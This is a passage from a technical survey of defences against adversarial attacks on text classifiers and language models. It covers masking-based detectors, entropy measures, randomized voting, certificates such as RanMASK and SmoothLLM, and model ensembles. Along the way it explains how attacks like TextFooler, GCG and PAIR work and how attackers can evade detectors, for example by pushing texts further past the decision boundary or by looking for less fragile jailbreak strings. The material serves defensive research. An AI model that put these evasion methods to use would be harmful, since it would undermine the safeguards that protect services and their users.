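Tuck and Verma tested GPS in 18 configurations, combining three datasets (IMDb, AG News and Yelp business reviews), three attacks (TextFooler, BERT-Attack and DeepWordBug) and two successors of BERT (RoBERTa and DeBERTa). Attacked texts were on average 1.89 times as sensitive to masking as unaltered ones, with a typical distance of 0.028 against 0.014. In one experiment out of nine, though, attacked texts were not more sensitive.

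Accuracy ranged from 75.5% to 96.8% and averaged 88.5%. Tuck and Verma summarize this as "over 85%", but accuracy was below 85% in five of the six configurations with BERT-Attack. On balanced test data, an accuracy of 88.5% means the share of unaltered texts flagged and the share of attacks missed average 11.5%.

GPS needs fewer runs than WDR. Masking only five words gave 98% of the performance of masking 50, so the number of runs need not grow with the length of the text.

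The detector usually transferred well to new data:

| Trained on | Tested on | F1 in training setting | F1 in new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | IMDb | 0.883 | 0.878 |
| IMDb | Yelp | 0.902 | 0.855 |
| RoBERTa | DeBERTa | 0.886 | 0.827 |
| TextFooler | BERT-Attack | 0.904 | 0.839 |
| DeepWordBug | TextFooler | 0.943 | 0.875 |
| DeepWordBug | BERT-Attack | 0.943 | 0.649 |

The last result is a failure, since flagging every text in a balanced test set would give an F1 of 0.667. Tuck and Verma's explanation is that DeepWordBug is the weakest of the three attacks, so a detector trained on its typos learns too little about subtler substitutions. A service that trained GPS only on misspellings could therefore have no useful protection against synonyms chosen by a language model.

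GPS also needs the classifier's gradients and hidden states. A company that rents a classifier through an online interface usually has access to neither. Tuck and Verma suggest computing the word ranking on a substitute model in that case, but GPS would still need a source of hidden states. It also needs attacked texts with labels to train the recurrent network.

Some detectors do not need examples of attacked texts. The detector in *Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors* (Colombo, Picot and colleagues, 2023) checks whether a text's hidden state lies deep among those of the training texts with the same label or on the fringe. It draws many random planes through the space of hidden states and computes the average share of these training texts on the same side as the new text. A low average suggests an attack. The detector by Yoo and colleagues also measures how unusual a hidden state is,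 but assumes that the hidden states of the training texts follow a bell-shaped distribution. Neither method requires removing words.

### Why masking random words almost works

As a control, Tuck and Verma masked 20 words chosen at random. Attacked texts were still 1.88 times as sensitive as unattacked ones, but the detector was much less accurate. The table adds two other ways of ranking words, with accuracy averaged over the 18 configurations. Attention rollout estimates how much the model attends to each word across its layers, and Grad-SAM combines attention with gradients.

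| Choice of words | Sensitivity of attacked texts relative to honest ones | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.93 | 88.5% |
| Grad-SAM | 1.84 | 84.6% |
| Attention rollout | 1.91 | 79.1% |
| Random | 1.88 | 77.5% |

The ratio is a poor guide to accuracy, since Grad-SAM has the lowest ratio and the second-highest accuracy.

The ratio for random words is also hard to reconcile with the idea that only the altered words are unusually sensitive. Twenty random words would include about half of the altered words in an AG News text of about 43 words, but fewer than one in ten in an IMDb review of 262 words. Yet random masking still detected DeepWordBug on IMDb with 93% to 94% accuracy, only slightly below gradient ranking. Tuck and Verma's averages compare attacked texts with unattacked ones, so they don't directly test the claim that altered words are more sensitive than naturally important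 ones.

A better explanation is that an attack makes the prediction more sensitive to words throughout the text. In the film review, for example, removing "absolutely", which the attacker hadn't changed, cuts the classifier's lead by 3.23 in the attacked version but by only 0.03 in the unattacked one. *Con-Detect* describes a detector based on a similar observation, that the words' contributions generally add up to more in attacked texts than in clean ones.

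Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *TextDefense*, build their detector on this effect. They define the importance $s_i$ of a word as the drop in the predicted class's probability when they delete it, and compute

$$H = -\sum_i |s_i| \log |s_i|.$$

They call $H$ an entropy, although the scores needn't add up to 1 as probabilities would. $H$ is high when many words have a moderate influence. One word with a score of 0.9 adds only about 0.09 to $H$, but ten words with scores of 0.09 add about 2.2 in total. Shen and colleagues found that in unattacked texts, either no single word mattered much or only a few relevant ones did. In attacked texts, many words mattered, including irrelevant ones. They attribute this to the attack hiding the evidence the classifier normally relies on, which magnifies the influence of whatever is left.

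TextDefense flags a text if $H$ exceeds a threshold. On Amazon product reviews, its AUC was between 0.96 and 0.98 against three attacks, including TextBugger, which mixes typos with synonyms. FGWS scored between 0.70 and 0.83 on the same texts. TextDefense needs only the classifier's probabilities, so it works through an online interface, and it uses attacked texts only to set the threshold. Shen and colleagues found that computing $H$ from a random sample of the words gives nearly the same value as using the full text, as expected if the fragility is spread throughout. On the Amazon reviews, one threshold that detected 96% of attacks also flagged 12% of unaltered reviews.

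Gradient ranking detects attacks much better than choosing words at random, even though random words also reveal the fragility. One likely reason is that altered words give a stronger signal on top of the general fragility. Averages over many texts can differ twofold even if the values for individual texts overlap a lot, and a random sample that misses the altered words increases the overlap. Tuck and Verma found that the ranking methods that were better at finding altered words also detected attacks more accurately on AG News (a rank correlation of 0.90) and Yelp (0.72). There was no significant correlation on IMDb or for DeepWordBug. The correlation was above 0.65 for BERT-Attack but 0.52 for TextFooler, although they report it as above 0.65 for word-level attacks in general.

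The other likely reason is that the importance scores are informative in themselves. The recurrent network receives them along with the distances, and in the random version they are all 1. With two classes, if $m$ is the gap between the logits, the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla \ell = -(1-p)\,\nabla m.$$

The factor $1-p$ is about 0.001 for the unattacked film review and 0.018 for the attacked one. Other things equal, the importance scores in the attacked review would be about 17 times as large, whichever words the attacker had changed. This factor can't be the whole explanation, because Grad-SAM does much better than attention alone even though it takes gradients of the logit, which don't include the factor. Using gradients to pick the words but withholding the importance scores from the detector would separate the two effects.

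Another result from Tuck and Verma suggests that detection depends on more than finding the altered words. They tried integrated gradients, a ranking method that takes more computation because it averages gradients over many steps. Going from 10 steps to 100 raised F1 from 0.803 to 0.839 but barely improved how well the method found the altered words. It took about seven times as long, and even with 100 steps its accuracy was 82.3%, compared with 88.7% for plain gradients on the same dataset, classifier and attack.

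### Texts just past the decision boundary

This fragility probably arises because attacks tend to stop just past the classifier's decision boundary, where many small changes can push the text back. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) point out in *Detecting Adversarial Samples through Sharpness of Loss Landscape* that training, by contrast, pushes ordinary texts away from the boundary. Gao, Dou and colleagues (2023) use a related effect in *On the Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Efficient Data-free Adversarial Detection*. Applying the same small disturbance to every text flips the labels of attacked texts but not of clean ones.

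Zheng and colleagues measure the fragility without removing any words. They slightly change the numbers that represent the words and search for the change that raises the loss most:

$$\max_{\lVert x' - x \rVert \le \epsilon} \ell(x', y^*).$$

Here $x$ is the numerical representation of the text, $y^*$ is the predicted label, and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change. If the loss rises steeply nearby, the text is in a "sharp" dip in the loss, and the detector flags it. The search follows the gradient uphill for several steps and must be about equally thorough for every text to make the comparison fair. Zheng and colleagues therefore shrink the steps as the search nears its goal and stop at the same level of convergence for each text. Without this adjustment, AUC on SST-2 under BERT-Attack fell from 0.954 to 0.811.

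With BERT as the classifier, the detector by Zheng and colleagues had an AUC under TextFooler of 0.988 on AG News, 0.960 on IMDb and 0.928 on SST-2. The detector by Yoo and colleagues, which needs no attacked texts for training, reached 0.945, 0.928 and 0.801. At a threshold that catches 95% of attacks, Zheng and colleagues' detector again did worse on short texts. It wrongly flagged 31.7% of unattacked SST-2 sentences under PWWS, but only 3.9% of unattacked AG News texts under TextFooler.

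Results for sharpness detection vary between studies. For RoBERTa on AG News under BERT-Attack, Zheng and colleagues report an accuracy of 94.1%, but Tuck and Verma measured 83.7%. Zheng and colleagues define accuracy as the best value over all possible thresholds, which inflates the figure, and Tuck and Verma used a modified version of the attack. In Tuck and Verma's tests, sharpness detection beat GPS in five of the 18 configurations, four of them with BERT-Attack. Its accuracy averaged 85.7%, slightly above the 84.2% for *TextShield* (2023), which combines several measures of word importance.

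The stricter version of TextFooler, which Morris and colleagues designed to preserve meaning and grammar, is much harder to detect. Against it, the AUC of sharpness detection fell from 0.988 to 0.728 on AG News and from 0.928 to 0.751 on SST-2, though only to 0.907 on IMDb. The best published figures are therefore for loose attacks. The strict attack succeeds on few texts, probably ones the classifier was already unsure about. If the unaltered originals also lie near the decision boundary, sharpness can't be used to distinguish them from the attacked versions.

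An attacker can also keep going after the label has changed. Shen and colleagues made attacks continue until the probability of the correct label fell below a target, and tested TextDefense on the results:

| Target probability | AUC, TextFooler | Success rate, TextFooler | Words changed, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.930 | 93% | 13% |
| 0.10 | 0.860 | 91% | 16% |
| 0.05 | 0.783 | 87% | 19% |
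| 0.02 | 0.662 | 76% | 23% |

At the lowest target, the average AUC over three attacks was 0.645, which Shen and colleagues call almost unusable. The texts with the most altered words were the hardest to detect, which strongly supports the idea that the detector responds to closeness to the boundary. The extra changes do make the text worse, and at the lowest target an automatic grammar checker accepted only 22% of TextFooler's output. That would probably bother someone writing fake reviews, though a spammer may not mind.

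TextDefense was also less reliable on texts written to fool a different classifier, with AUCs between 0.81 and 0.94. Such texts don't necessarily lie just past the decision boundary of the classifier they are later used against.

Some of the attacks counted as missed by the detector changed the text's meaning, so the classifier was right to change its label. For example, when PWWS attacked toxic comments, it often replaced "stupid" with "stunned" and "suck" with "draw", and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting comments are no longer toxic.

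### Uncertainty in a language model's answer

A detector like WDR could protect an injection filter, which is a classifier, but a jailbreak targets a model that writes text and has no class label to flip. *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy* (Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how uncertain the model's predictions are for the first words of its answer.

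They expect a model to be fairly certain when it answers a harmless question, and also when it refuses an openly harmful one, since its training included many refusals. A jailbreak that gets an answer to a harmful request leads the model into text for which it has had little practice, so it should be less certain. Their system, SENTRY, computes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\ln p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, y)\;\tilde{R}_i,$$

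where $y$ is the prompt, $x_i$ is the $i$-th token of the answer and $N$ is the number of tokens. The term $-\ln p$ is large when the model considered a token improbable. It is 0.1 for a token with a probability of 0.9 and 1.6 for one with a probability of 0.2. The weight $\tilde{R}_i$ shows how much the meaning of the sentence changes without that token, so that the choice between "a" and "the" counts for little. The weights add up to 1, which keeps short refusals comparable with longer answers.

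SENTRY also removes one token at a time, but it removes them from the answer and only to set the weights. It needs ten tokens of output and their probabilities, which some commercial services provide. Rubenbauer and colleagues tested it on several model families, including Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek, first with a small set of prompts and then with 200 harmless, 200 openly harmful and 200 jailbreak prompts. They report clearly higher scores for the jailbreak prompts, but acknowledge limits with specific models and with attackers who adapt to the method. The jailbreak techniques they first selected also had little or no effect on some models, including Llama 2, for which they had to find a different set. The method assumes that a model has had safety training, since there is no reason to expect uncertainty from a model that readily answers harmful questions.

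Uncertainty may be better measured inside the model than at its final output. An abstract published by MCML, a German research centre for machine learning, reports that the entropy signal of jailbreaks is strongest in a model's middle layers and weaker in the last one. *Real-Time Jailbreak Detection via Safety-Weighted Semantic Entropy Probes* (Yigit, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) describes a small network trained to estimate the risk from hidden states before the model writes anything. The paper reports an AUC of 0.989 on a small Llama model. The test compared harmful prompts with harmless ones, so part of that score may come from recognizing harmful subjects rather than jailbreak techniques.

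Another approach measures how unpredictable the prompt is to the model, instead of examining the model's answer. The detector in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* sets a baseline from the system's own instructions, then checks the prompt token by token and flags a lasting shift from that baseline. It is meant for jailbreaks that append a natural-sounding, computer-generated passage to a request, which ordinary checks of text quality often miss.

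## Voting over altered copies of one input

An ensemble doesn't need more than one model. A single classifier can label many randomly altered copies of a text, and a voting rule can combine the results into one verdict. If $T(x)$ is a randomly altered copy of the text $x$, the ensemble predicts

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\, P\big(F(T(x)) = c\big),$$

the class that the classifier $F$ gives to the largest share of copies. MaskPure and DiffuseDef both use copies in this way as part of a cleaner. The method depends on the fragility of attacked texts, since random edits often restore their original label but rarely change the label of an honest text.

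### Randomized Substitution and Vote

Wang, Xiong and He (2021), in *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote*, use such a vote as a detector. Their method, RSV, has four steps:

1. Set aside the most frequent words in the training data, such as "a" and "the", because replacing them doesn't help against attacks and harms accuracy on honest texts.
2. Pick 60% of the words at random (80% on IMDb, where texts are longer) and replace each with a random synonym. The synonyms come from WordNet and from up to six neighbours in a space of word embeddings.
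3. Make 25 copies in this way, run the classifier on each, and add up the logits for each class.
4. Flag the text if the class with the highest total differs from the classifier's prediction for the original input. The winning class becomes the restored label.

RSV always returns the class that wins the vote. When it doesn't flag the text, that class matches the model's original prediction. Its accuracy at restoring labels is therefore the accuracy of the vote. RSV has no threshold, so a service can't directly trade missed attacks for false alarms.

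In one example, the classifier labeled a news item about a flaw in web browsers as science and technology with 99.0% confidence. TextFooler changed words such as "browsing" and "flaw", which switched the prediction to world news with 54.2% confidence. RSV's copies were in poor English, and one had "blue users at risk" instead of "puts users at risk", but together they restored the correct label with 93.6% confidence, compared with 56.6% for DISP and 61.5% for FGWS.

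Wang, Xiong and He ran five static attacks, all based on synonyms, on 1,000 texts from each dataset. The table gives BERT's average accuracy on the attacked texts, in percent:

| Dataset | No defence | DISP | FGWS | RSV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 14.6 | 66.6 | 82.0 | 88.7 |
| AG News | 65.2 | 84.6 | 88.4 | 91.7 |
| Yahoo! | 15.5 | 52.4 | 63.8 | 69.5 |

The paper reports an average of 92.8 for RSV on AG News, but its five separate figures average 91.7. The attacks on AG News were mild. TextFooler left undefended BERT with 61.3% accuracy in these tests, compared with 19.1% in the tests of Dual Masking and 10.2% in those of DiffuseDef.

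On unaltered texts, RSV changed BERT's accuracy by less than one percentage point on each dataset. The false positive rate can't be calculated from this change, because false alarms that correct mistakes offset those that cause them, and false alarms that swap one wrong label for another don't affect accuracy. Such swaps could be common on Yahoo!, where BERT mislabels almost a quarter of unaltered texts.

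RSV runs the classifier 26 times per text, once on the original and once on each of 25 copies. Ten copies would probably be enough, since accuracy on AG News hardly improved with more. RSV kept most of its accuracy against an attacker who could query the detector, but such a test covers only the attacks that someone has run.

### Proofs based on synonyms

A certificate is a proof that no change within stated limits can alter the outcome of the vote. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) provides one for cases where attackers can replace words only with synonyms from a known table.

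SAFER makes each copy by replacing every word with a random choice from a set of up to 100 related words. If an attacker swaps a word for its synonym, SAFER draws from a slightly different set. Suppose the two sets share 98% of their words. The swap can then affect at most 2% of the copies. If the attacker replaces $R$ words and the overlaps are $q_1, \dots, q_R$, the share of votes for any class changes by at most

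$$1 - q_1 q_2 \cdots q_R.$$

For ten words with 98% overlap, the winner's share of the vote can fall by up to 18 percentage points. With two classes, the label is safe if that share exceeds one half by more than this amount.

Certified accuracy is the share of texts that the vote labels correctly and for which the proof succeeds. With BERT on IMDb, SAFER reached 87.35%, even when the attacker could replace every word in the review. On Amazon reviews, it reached only 24.9% with a smaller network, though this was higher than the best earlier method's 14.0%.

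With the smaller network on IMDb, enlarging the sets from 20 to 100 words raised certified accuracy from 65.6% to 81.2% and lowered ordinary accuracy only slightly, from 88.5% to 88.1%. With 1,000 words, the copies differed so much from the original that ordinary accuracy fell to 67.5%.

The weak point is the table. BERT-Attack generates its own replacements and DeepWordBug misspells words, so the proof covers neither of them.

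### Proofs based on masking

RanMASK, the method in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023), does not need a synonym table. It masks random words in each copy of the input and uses a classifier trained on similarly masked text. It assumes a limit on how many words the attacker can change, but allows any replacement, including a misspelling.

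Suppose a text has $n$ words and each copy keeps $k$ of them at random and masks the rest. An attacker changes $d$ words. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to choose the words to keep, and $\binom{n-d}{k}$ of these avoid every changed word. In those cases, the masked copy of the attacked text is identical to the masked copy of the original, so the classifier must give both the same label. Only the remaining copies can vote differently. If $p(x)$ is the share of copies that vote for the winning class, then

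$$p(x) - p(x_{\text{adv}}) \le \Delta_d = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-d}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

With two classes, the winner keeps its majority if

$$p(x) - \Delta_d > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Take a text of 20 words for which 95% of the copies vote "positive", and let each copy keep six words. A single changed word is masked in 14 out of 20 copies, so the vote share can fall by at most 0.30, to 0.65. Both of two changed words are masked with a probability of $\frac{14}{20}\cdot\frac{13}{19} = 0.48$. The share could then fall by 0.52, to 0.43, and the proof fails. (A successful attack need not exist, but the proof can't rule it out.) Keeping only two words per copy makes the guarantee much stronger:

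| Changed words | Largest fall, 6 kept | Lowest share, 6 kept | Largest fall, 2 kept | Lowest share, 2 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.447 | 0.503 |
| 6 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.43 |

When each copy keeps two words, the proof covers up to five changed words, but only if 95% of the copies still get the same label. That level of agreement is hard to reach when the classifier sees only two words at a time. If "love" is the only word in a review that expresses an opinion, 10% of the copies contain it, and the classifier has to guess the label of the rest.

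The experiments by Zeng and colleagues show this cost. In the table, "certified words" is the number of changed words that the certificate covers for at least half of the texts:

| Words masked | AG News accuracy | AG News certified words | SST-2 accuracy | SST-2 certified words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 | 91.2% | 1 |
| 60% | 95.7% | 2 | 84.3% | 1 |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 | 81.4% | 2 |
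| 90% | 91.1% | 5 | 49.6% | none |

A few words are often enough to identify a news item's topic, because many of its words indicate it. But the sentiment of a short review may depend on one or two words, and with 90% masking the classifier does no better than chance. Filling in the masked words, as Gietz and Kalita do in MaskPure, doesn't seem to help. With 60% masking on AG News, MaskPure also certifies robustness to changes in two words, with a slightly lower accuracy of 94.0%.

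A 43-word text with four words kept has 123,410 possible copies. RanMASK therefore estimates the vote share from 5,000 random copies and uses the lower end of a confidence range, so each certificate holds with 95% confidence. If 95% of the 5,000 copies agree, the lower end is about 94.5%, which is just too low to certify the fifth word in the example above. A service that only returns a label can use far fewer copies. Zeng and colleagues used 100 when they tested RanMASK against attacks.

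The published certificates also rely on an approximation. An attacker can't take away votes that the winner never had, so Zeng and colleagues multiply $\Delta_d$ by $\beta$, the winner's share among the copies that keep at least one of the words to be changed. This is valid, but $\beta$ depends on which words the attacker picks. Zeng and colleagues estimate $\beta$ for randomly chosen words, find that it is almost equal to $p(x)$, and use $p(x)$ instead. A real attacker would pick the words that most influence the prediction, and copies that keep those words probably vote for the winner more often than average, which would make $\beta$ larger than $p(x)$.

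Setting $\beta$ to 1, as in the derivation above, avoids the problem but makes certificates harder to obtain. For a 43-word text with four words kept, certifying five changed words then requires a vote share of 90% rather than 84%. MaskPure's certificates use the same approximation.

### What the certificates leave out

Attackers may change more words than a certificate covers. On AG News, RanMASK's median certificate covers changes to five words, but TextFooler altered seven or eight words per text in the sample that Yang and colleagues examined. A paraphrase can change almost every word.

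The bound above also doesn't cover insertions or deletions, because its proof compares two texts of the same length, position by position. An extra word at the start moves every later word to a new position. A separate proof might cover such edits.

In another respect, the guarantee is too strong, because it covers any replacement, including one that reverses the meaning. If a review is positive only because of the word "love", changing that word to "hate" should change the label. A certificate for one changed word would guarantee that the label wrongly stays the same.

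A certificate ensures only that similar texts receive the same label, even if that label is wrong. *RobustMask* (2025) extends the masking approach to systems that rank documents, where an attacker edits a document to change its position in the ranking.

### How the voting rule affects the results

Zeng and colleagues also measured accuracy under attacks that could query the defended system. On AG News, TextFooler cut the accuracy of undefended BERT to 5.6%. The defences did much better, but the results depended on how they combined the copies:

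| Defence | Accuracy when adding logits | Accuracy when counting votes |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 26.1% | 78.6% |
| RanMASK, 5% masked | 13.2% | 68.6% |
| RanMASK, 90% masked | 47.3% | 51.9% |

As with MaskPure, counting votes hides the scores that guide TextFooler. Masking 5% of an AG News text removes about two words and certifies almost nothing, so most of the 68.6% must come from hiding the scores. Zeng and colleagues recommend summing logits for showing that a defence works, though they expect vote counting to help in real use. SAFER also had the advantage in this test of using the same synonym table as TextFooler.

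*Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) supports this reading. In its tests, a classifier with random masking was most robust with a single copy and became more vulnerable as copies were added. More copies make the output steadier, which gives the attacker a clearer signal. This doesn't affect RSV's static results, because those attacks never queried RSV.

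Random masking also lowers accuracy on ordinary text. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) found that RanMASK lost more of this accuracy than other defences and needed careful tuning of the masking rate.

### Voting over altered prompts

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to jailbreaks. A model that writes text has no class label to vote on, so a separate check, called a judge, decides whether each answer is a jailbreak. SmoothLLM makes $N$ copies of the prompt, randomly changes $q$% of the characters in each, and runs the model on all of them. If more than half of the answers are jailbreaks, it returns one of those; otherwise, it returns one of the others.

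The method works best against GCG, an automated attack that appends a string of gibberish to a harmful request. Changing a tenth of the string's characters usually makes the attack fail. With $q = 10$ and two copies, replacing characters cut GCG's success rate from 98.0% to 13.9% on the model Vicuna and from 52.0% to 3.1% on Llama 2. Two copies help this much because the attack has to succeed on both to win a majority. With more than six copies, the success rate fell below 1% on both models.

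Fluent jailbreaks are harder to disrupt. PAIR, which uses a language model to refine the prompt, still succeeded about half as often as before on Vicuna and GPT-4, although its success rate on GPT-3.5 fell by a factor of 29. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaces the random character changes with rewrites that preserve the prompt's meaning. It reports a better balance between safety and ordinary performance than the other defences it tested.

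Typos also make ordinary prompts harder to answer. With 20 copies and 5% of the characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on a set of common-sense questions fell from 76.7% to 70.3%, and Vicuna's fell from 77.4% to 71.9%.

Robey and colleagues point out that GCG needs about 256,000 queries to find one string, while SmoothLLM typically uses at most 20 per prompt. But the defender has to run copies of harmless prompts too. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, running ten copies of each prompt takes 10,000 runs per attack. That is still far fewer than the attacker's 256,000 queries, unless attackers reuse their strings and so need fewer queries per attack.

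SmoothLLM has a certificate as well. It assumes that an attack fails whenever at least $k$ characters of its string change, and that it succeeds otherwise. From this, Robey and colleagues calculate $\alpha$, the probability that a random copy doesn't produce a jailbreak. The probability that the whole defence succeeds is then

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t}\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

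If $\alpha$ is 0.8, two copies give a probability of 0.96 and ten copies give 0.994.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, show that the assumption rarely holds. When they replaced $k$ random characters in GCG strings for Llama 2, the success rate fell gradually, roughly following

$$0.292\,e^{-0.376k} + 0.013.$$

According to this curve, about 1% of attacks would still succeed no matter how many characters change. Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore assume only that an attack fails with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ once $k$ characters have changed. For $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the curve gives $k = 6$.

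This is more realistic, but it is a weaker kind of guarantee than RanMASK's. RanMASK's basic bound holds for any replacement of up to $d$ words, whereas SmoothLLM's certificate holds only for attacks as fragile as those measured, and an attacker can look for less fragile strings. Kumarappan and Mehrotra note that a less fragile attack such as PAIR would need a larger $k$, and they tested only two models with 7 billion parameters.

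### Extracting the core meaning first

In *CluCERT* (AAAI 2026), Wang, Jin and colleagues try to certify the classifications of large language models with less computation. A language model first ranks the words of the input by importance, and CluCERT keeps only the most important ones. For example, it shortens a sentence praising an airline's handling of delays to "response delayed flights was thoughtful and showed genuine concern passengers".

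CluCERT then makes 1,000 copies with random synonyms, mostly from WordNet. It groups the copies by meaning and keeps only the largest group, to remove copies in which a bad synonym has changed the meaning. The language model labels the remaining copies, and the most common label becomes the prediction.

To certify $t$ changed words, CluCERT requires that for every other class $j$,

$$\underline{p}_c - \overline{p}_j > 2\gamma\Delta_t.$$

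Here $\underline{p}_c$ is a cautious low estimate of the winner's vote share, and $\overline{p}_j$ is a cautious high estimate of the rival's. $\Delta_t$ is the same quantity as in RanMASK's bound, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, measures how easily the label changes when a copy keeps a changed word. The factor of 2 appears because an attack can move votes from the winner to the rival.

Wang, Jin and colleagues report these average numbers of certified words with GPT-3.5 as the classifier. SelfDenoise is an earlier method in which a language model fills in masked words. GSM8K is a set of math word problems.

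| Method | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| SelfDenoise | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT without grouping | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

Grouping the copies by meaning adds little. In tests with actual attacks on Vicuna, TextBugger succeeded on 29.8% of AG News texts with CluCERT and 47.1% with RanMASK. On SST-2, the rates were 41.3% and 52.3%.

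There is good reason to doubt that CluCERT's certificates are guarantees, because its proof assumes that the original and the attacked text produce identical copies whenever all the changed words are replaced. This is true of masks, which hide a word completely, but a synonym depends on the word it replaces. If an attacker changes "thoughtful" to "polite", CluCERT will draw from the synonyms of "polite". SAFER accounts for this by measuring how much the two sets of synonyms overlap, but CluCERT's proof doesn't.

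The certificate also applies to the shortened text, whereas an attacker edits the full text. A single edit could change the language model's ranking and so alter several of the words CluCERT keeps. In addition, $\gamma$ should reflect the worst case, but the appendix to *CluCERT* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, replaces it with the winner's vote share, much as Zeng and colleagues do with $\beta$. The numbers in the table are better read as estimates of how stable the labels are.

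CluCERT is about 6.8 times as fast as SelfDenoise at processing 1,000 copies, mainly because it looks up synonyms instead of getting them from a language model. But the model still has to label every copy that survives the grouping. A service with a million messages could need several hundred million calls to a large language model.

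## Cross-checking one input with several models

Voting over altered copies of a text relies on one classifier, so all the votes share its weaknesses. Another kind of ensemble gives the same text to several different models. Static attacks such as TextFooler target only one classifier and often fail to fool other models. If the models disagree about a text, someone may have tampered with it, and the models that still give the original label can correct the prediction.

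### Any, most or all

The members of such an ensemble need a voting rule. Suppose $k$ detectors each flag a text with probability $q$, and their errors are independent. The probability that at least $t$ of them flag it is

$$\sum_{j=t}^{k}\binom{k}{j}q^j(1-q)^{k-j}.$$

Here $q$ is the recall for attacked texts and the false positive rate for untouched texts. The table applies the formula to three detectors, each with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate. The last three columns assume a million messages, 1,000 of which are attacks.

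| Rule | Recall | False positive rate | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 80% | 5% | 800 | 49,950 | 1.6% |
| Any of three flags | 99.2% | 14.3% | 992 | 142,482 | 0.7% |
| Majority flags | 89.6% | 0.7% | 896 | 7,243 | 11.0% |
| All three flag | 51.2% | 0.01% | 512 | 125 | 80.4% |

The majority rule has higher recall and fewer false alarms than a single detector. Flagging an input when any one detector votes to flag it catches 192 more attacks than a single detector, but raises about 480 more false alarms for each extra attack caught.

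These gains depend on the detectors making independent errors. If all three always made the same mistakes, every rule would give 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate. A majority vote can even do worse than one detector. If every error is shared by exactly two of the three detectors, the majority's recall falls to 70% and its false positive rate rises to 7.5%.

A weighted sum is more flexible. It flags a text if

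$$\sum_i w_i\, s_i(x) > \tau,$$

where $s_i(x)$ is the score from member $i$, $w_i$ is that member's weight and $\tau$ is a threshold. With equal weights and yes-or-no scores, different thresholds give the three rules in the table. Developers can also learn the weights from labelled texts, so that reliable members count for more. The weights and the threshold then suit the attacks and the honest texts in that data, and they may not suit what the service receives later.

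Voting can also raise accuracy on ordinary inputs. In *Denoising and Verification Cross-Layer Ensemble Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Chow, Wei and colleagues (2019) give the example of five independent classifiers that are each right 70% of the time and whose majority vote is right 83.7% of the time. But real models share many errors. The paper's ten classifiers for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, have an average accuracy of 93.9%. If their errors were independent, a majority vote would be wrong on fewer than one image in 1,000. The combined prediction was wrong on 3.9% of images, while the best classifier alone was wrong on 2.8%.

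### Training models to disagree

Much of the early work on disagreement as a signal used images. Bagnall, Bunescu and Stewart (2017), in *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples*, trained five image classifiers together to agree on ordinary images and disagree on unfamiliar ones. The training minimizes

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\ln \sigma_n^y(x)\;+\;\lambda\binom{N}{2}^{-1}\sum_{n<m}\sigma_n(\tilde{x})\cdot\sigma_m(\tilde{x}).$$

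Here $\sigma_n(x)$ is the list of probabilities that member $n$ gives to the classes for the image $x$, $y$ is the correct class, and $\tilde{x}$ is a copy of the image with random noise added. The first term is small when the members label the original image correctly. The second is the average agreement between pairs of members on the noisy copy. A pair's agreement is 1 if both members are certain of the same class and 0 if no class gets a nonzero probability from both. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

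Each member of the ensemble ranks the classes for a new image, starting from 0 for the most likely. The ensemble adds up the ranks for each class and uses the lowest total as its measure of disagreement. If three members put "horse" first and two put it second, the total for "horse" is 2. On CIFAR-10 the detector flagged an image if the lowest total was above 5.

The ensemble flagged 4.6% of ordinary images. When the attacker had full access to the ensemble but tried only to change its label, it flagged between 42.6% and 99.8% of attacked images, depending on the attack. It also flagged 39.2% of images with harmless random noise, most of which it would have labelled correctly. The members had learned to disagree about unfamiliar images, whether or not anyone had attacked them. A text detector trained this way might flag slang, dialect or careless typing.

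### Several denoisers and several models

Chow and colleagues combined disagreement among classifiers with image cleaning in a system called MODEF. Two denoisers clean the image, and a team of other classifiers then labels each cleaned version. Each denoiser is a network trained to reconstruct images that had a particular kind of noise added. MODEF picks its classifiers from a pool of ten to form a team whose members often disagree.

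The tests on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, allow a comparison between the team and its best member. Chow and colleagues built ten attacks against a neural network and applied each to 100 digits. An image counts as "handled" if the system labeled it correctly or flagged it.

| System | Attacked digits handled | Ordinary digits labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Target network alone | 12% | 99.4% |
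| Best single checker | 88% | 98.3% |
| Team of three checkers | 89% | 98.9% |
| Team with two denoisers | 94% | 98.6% |

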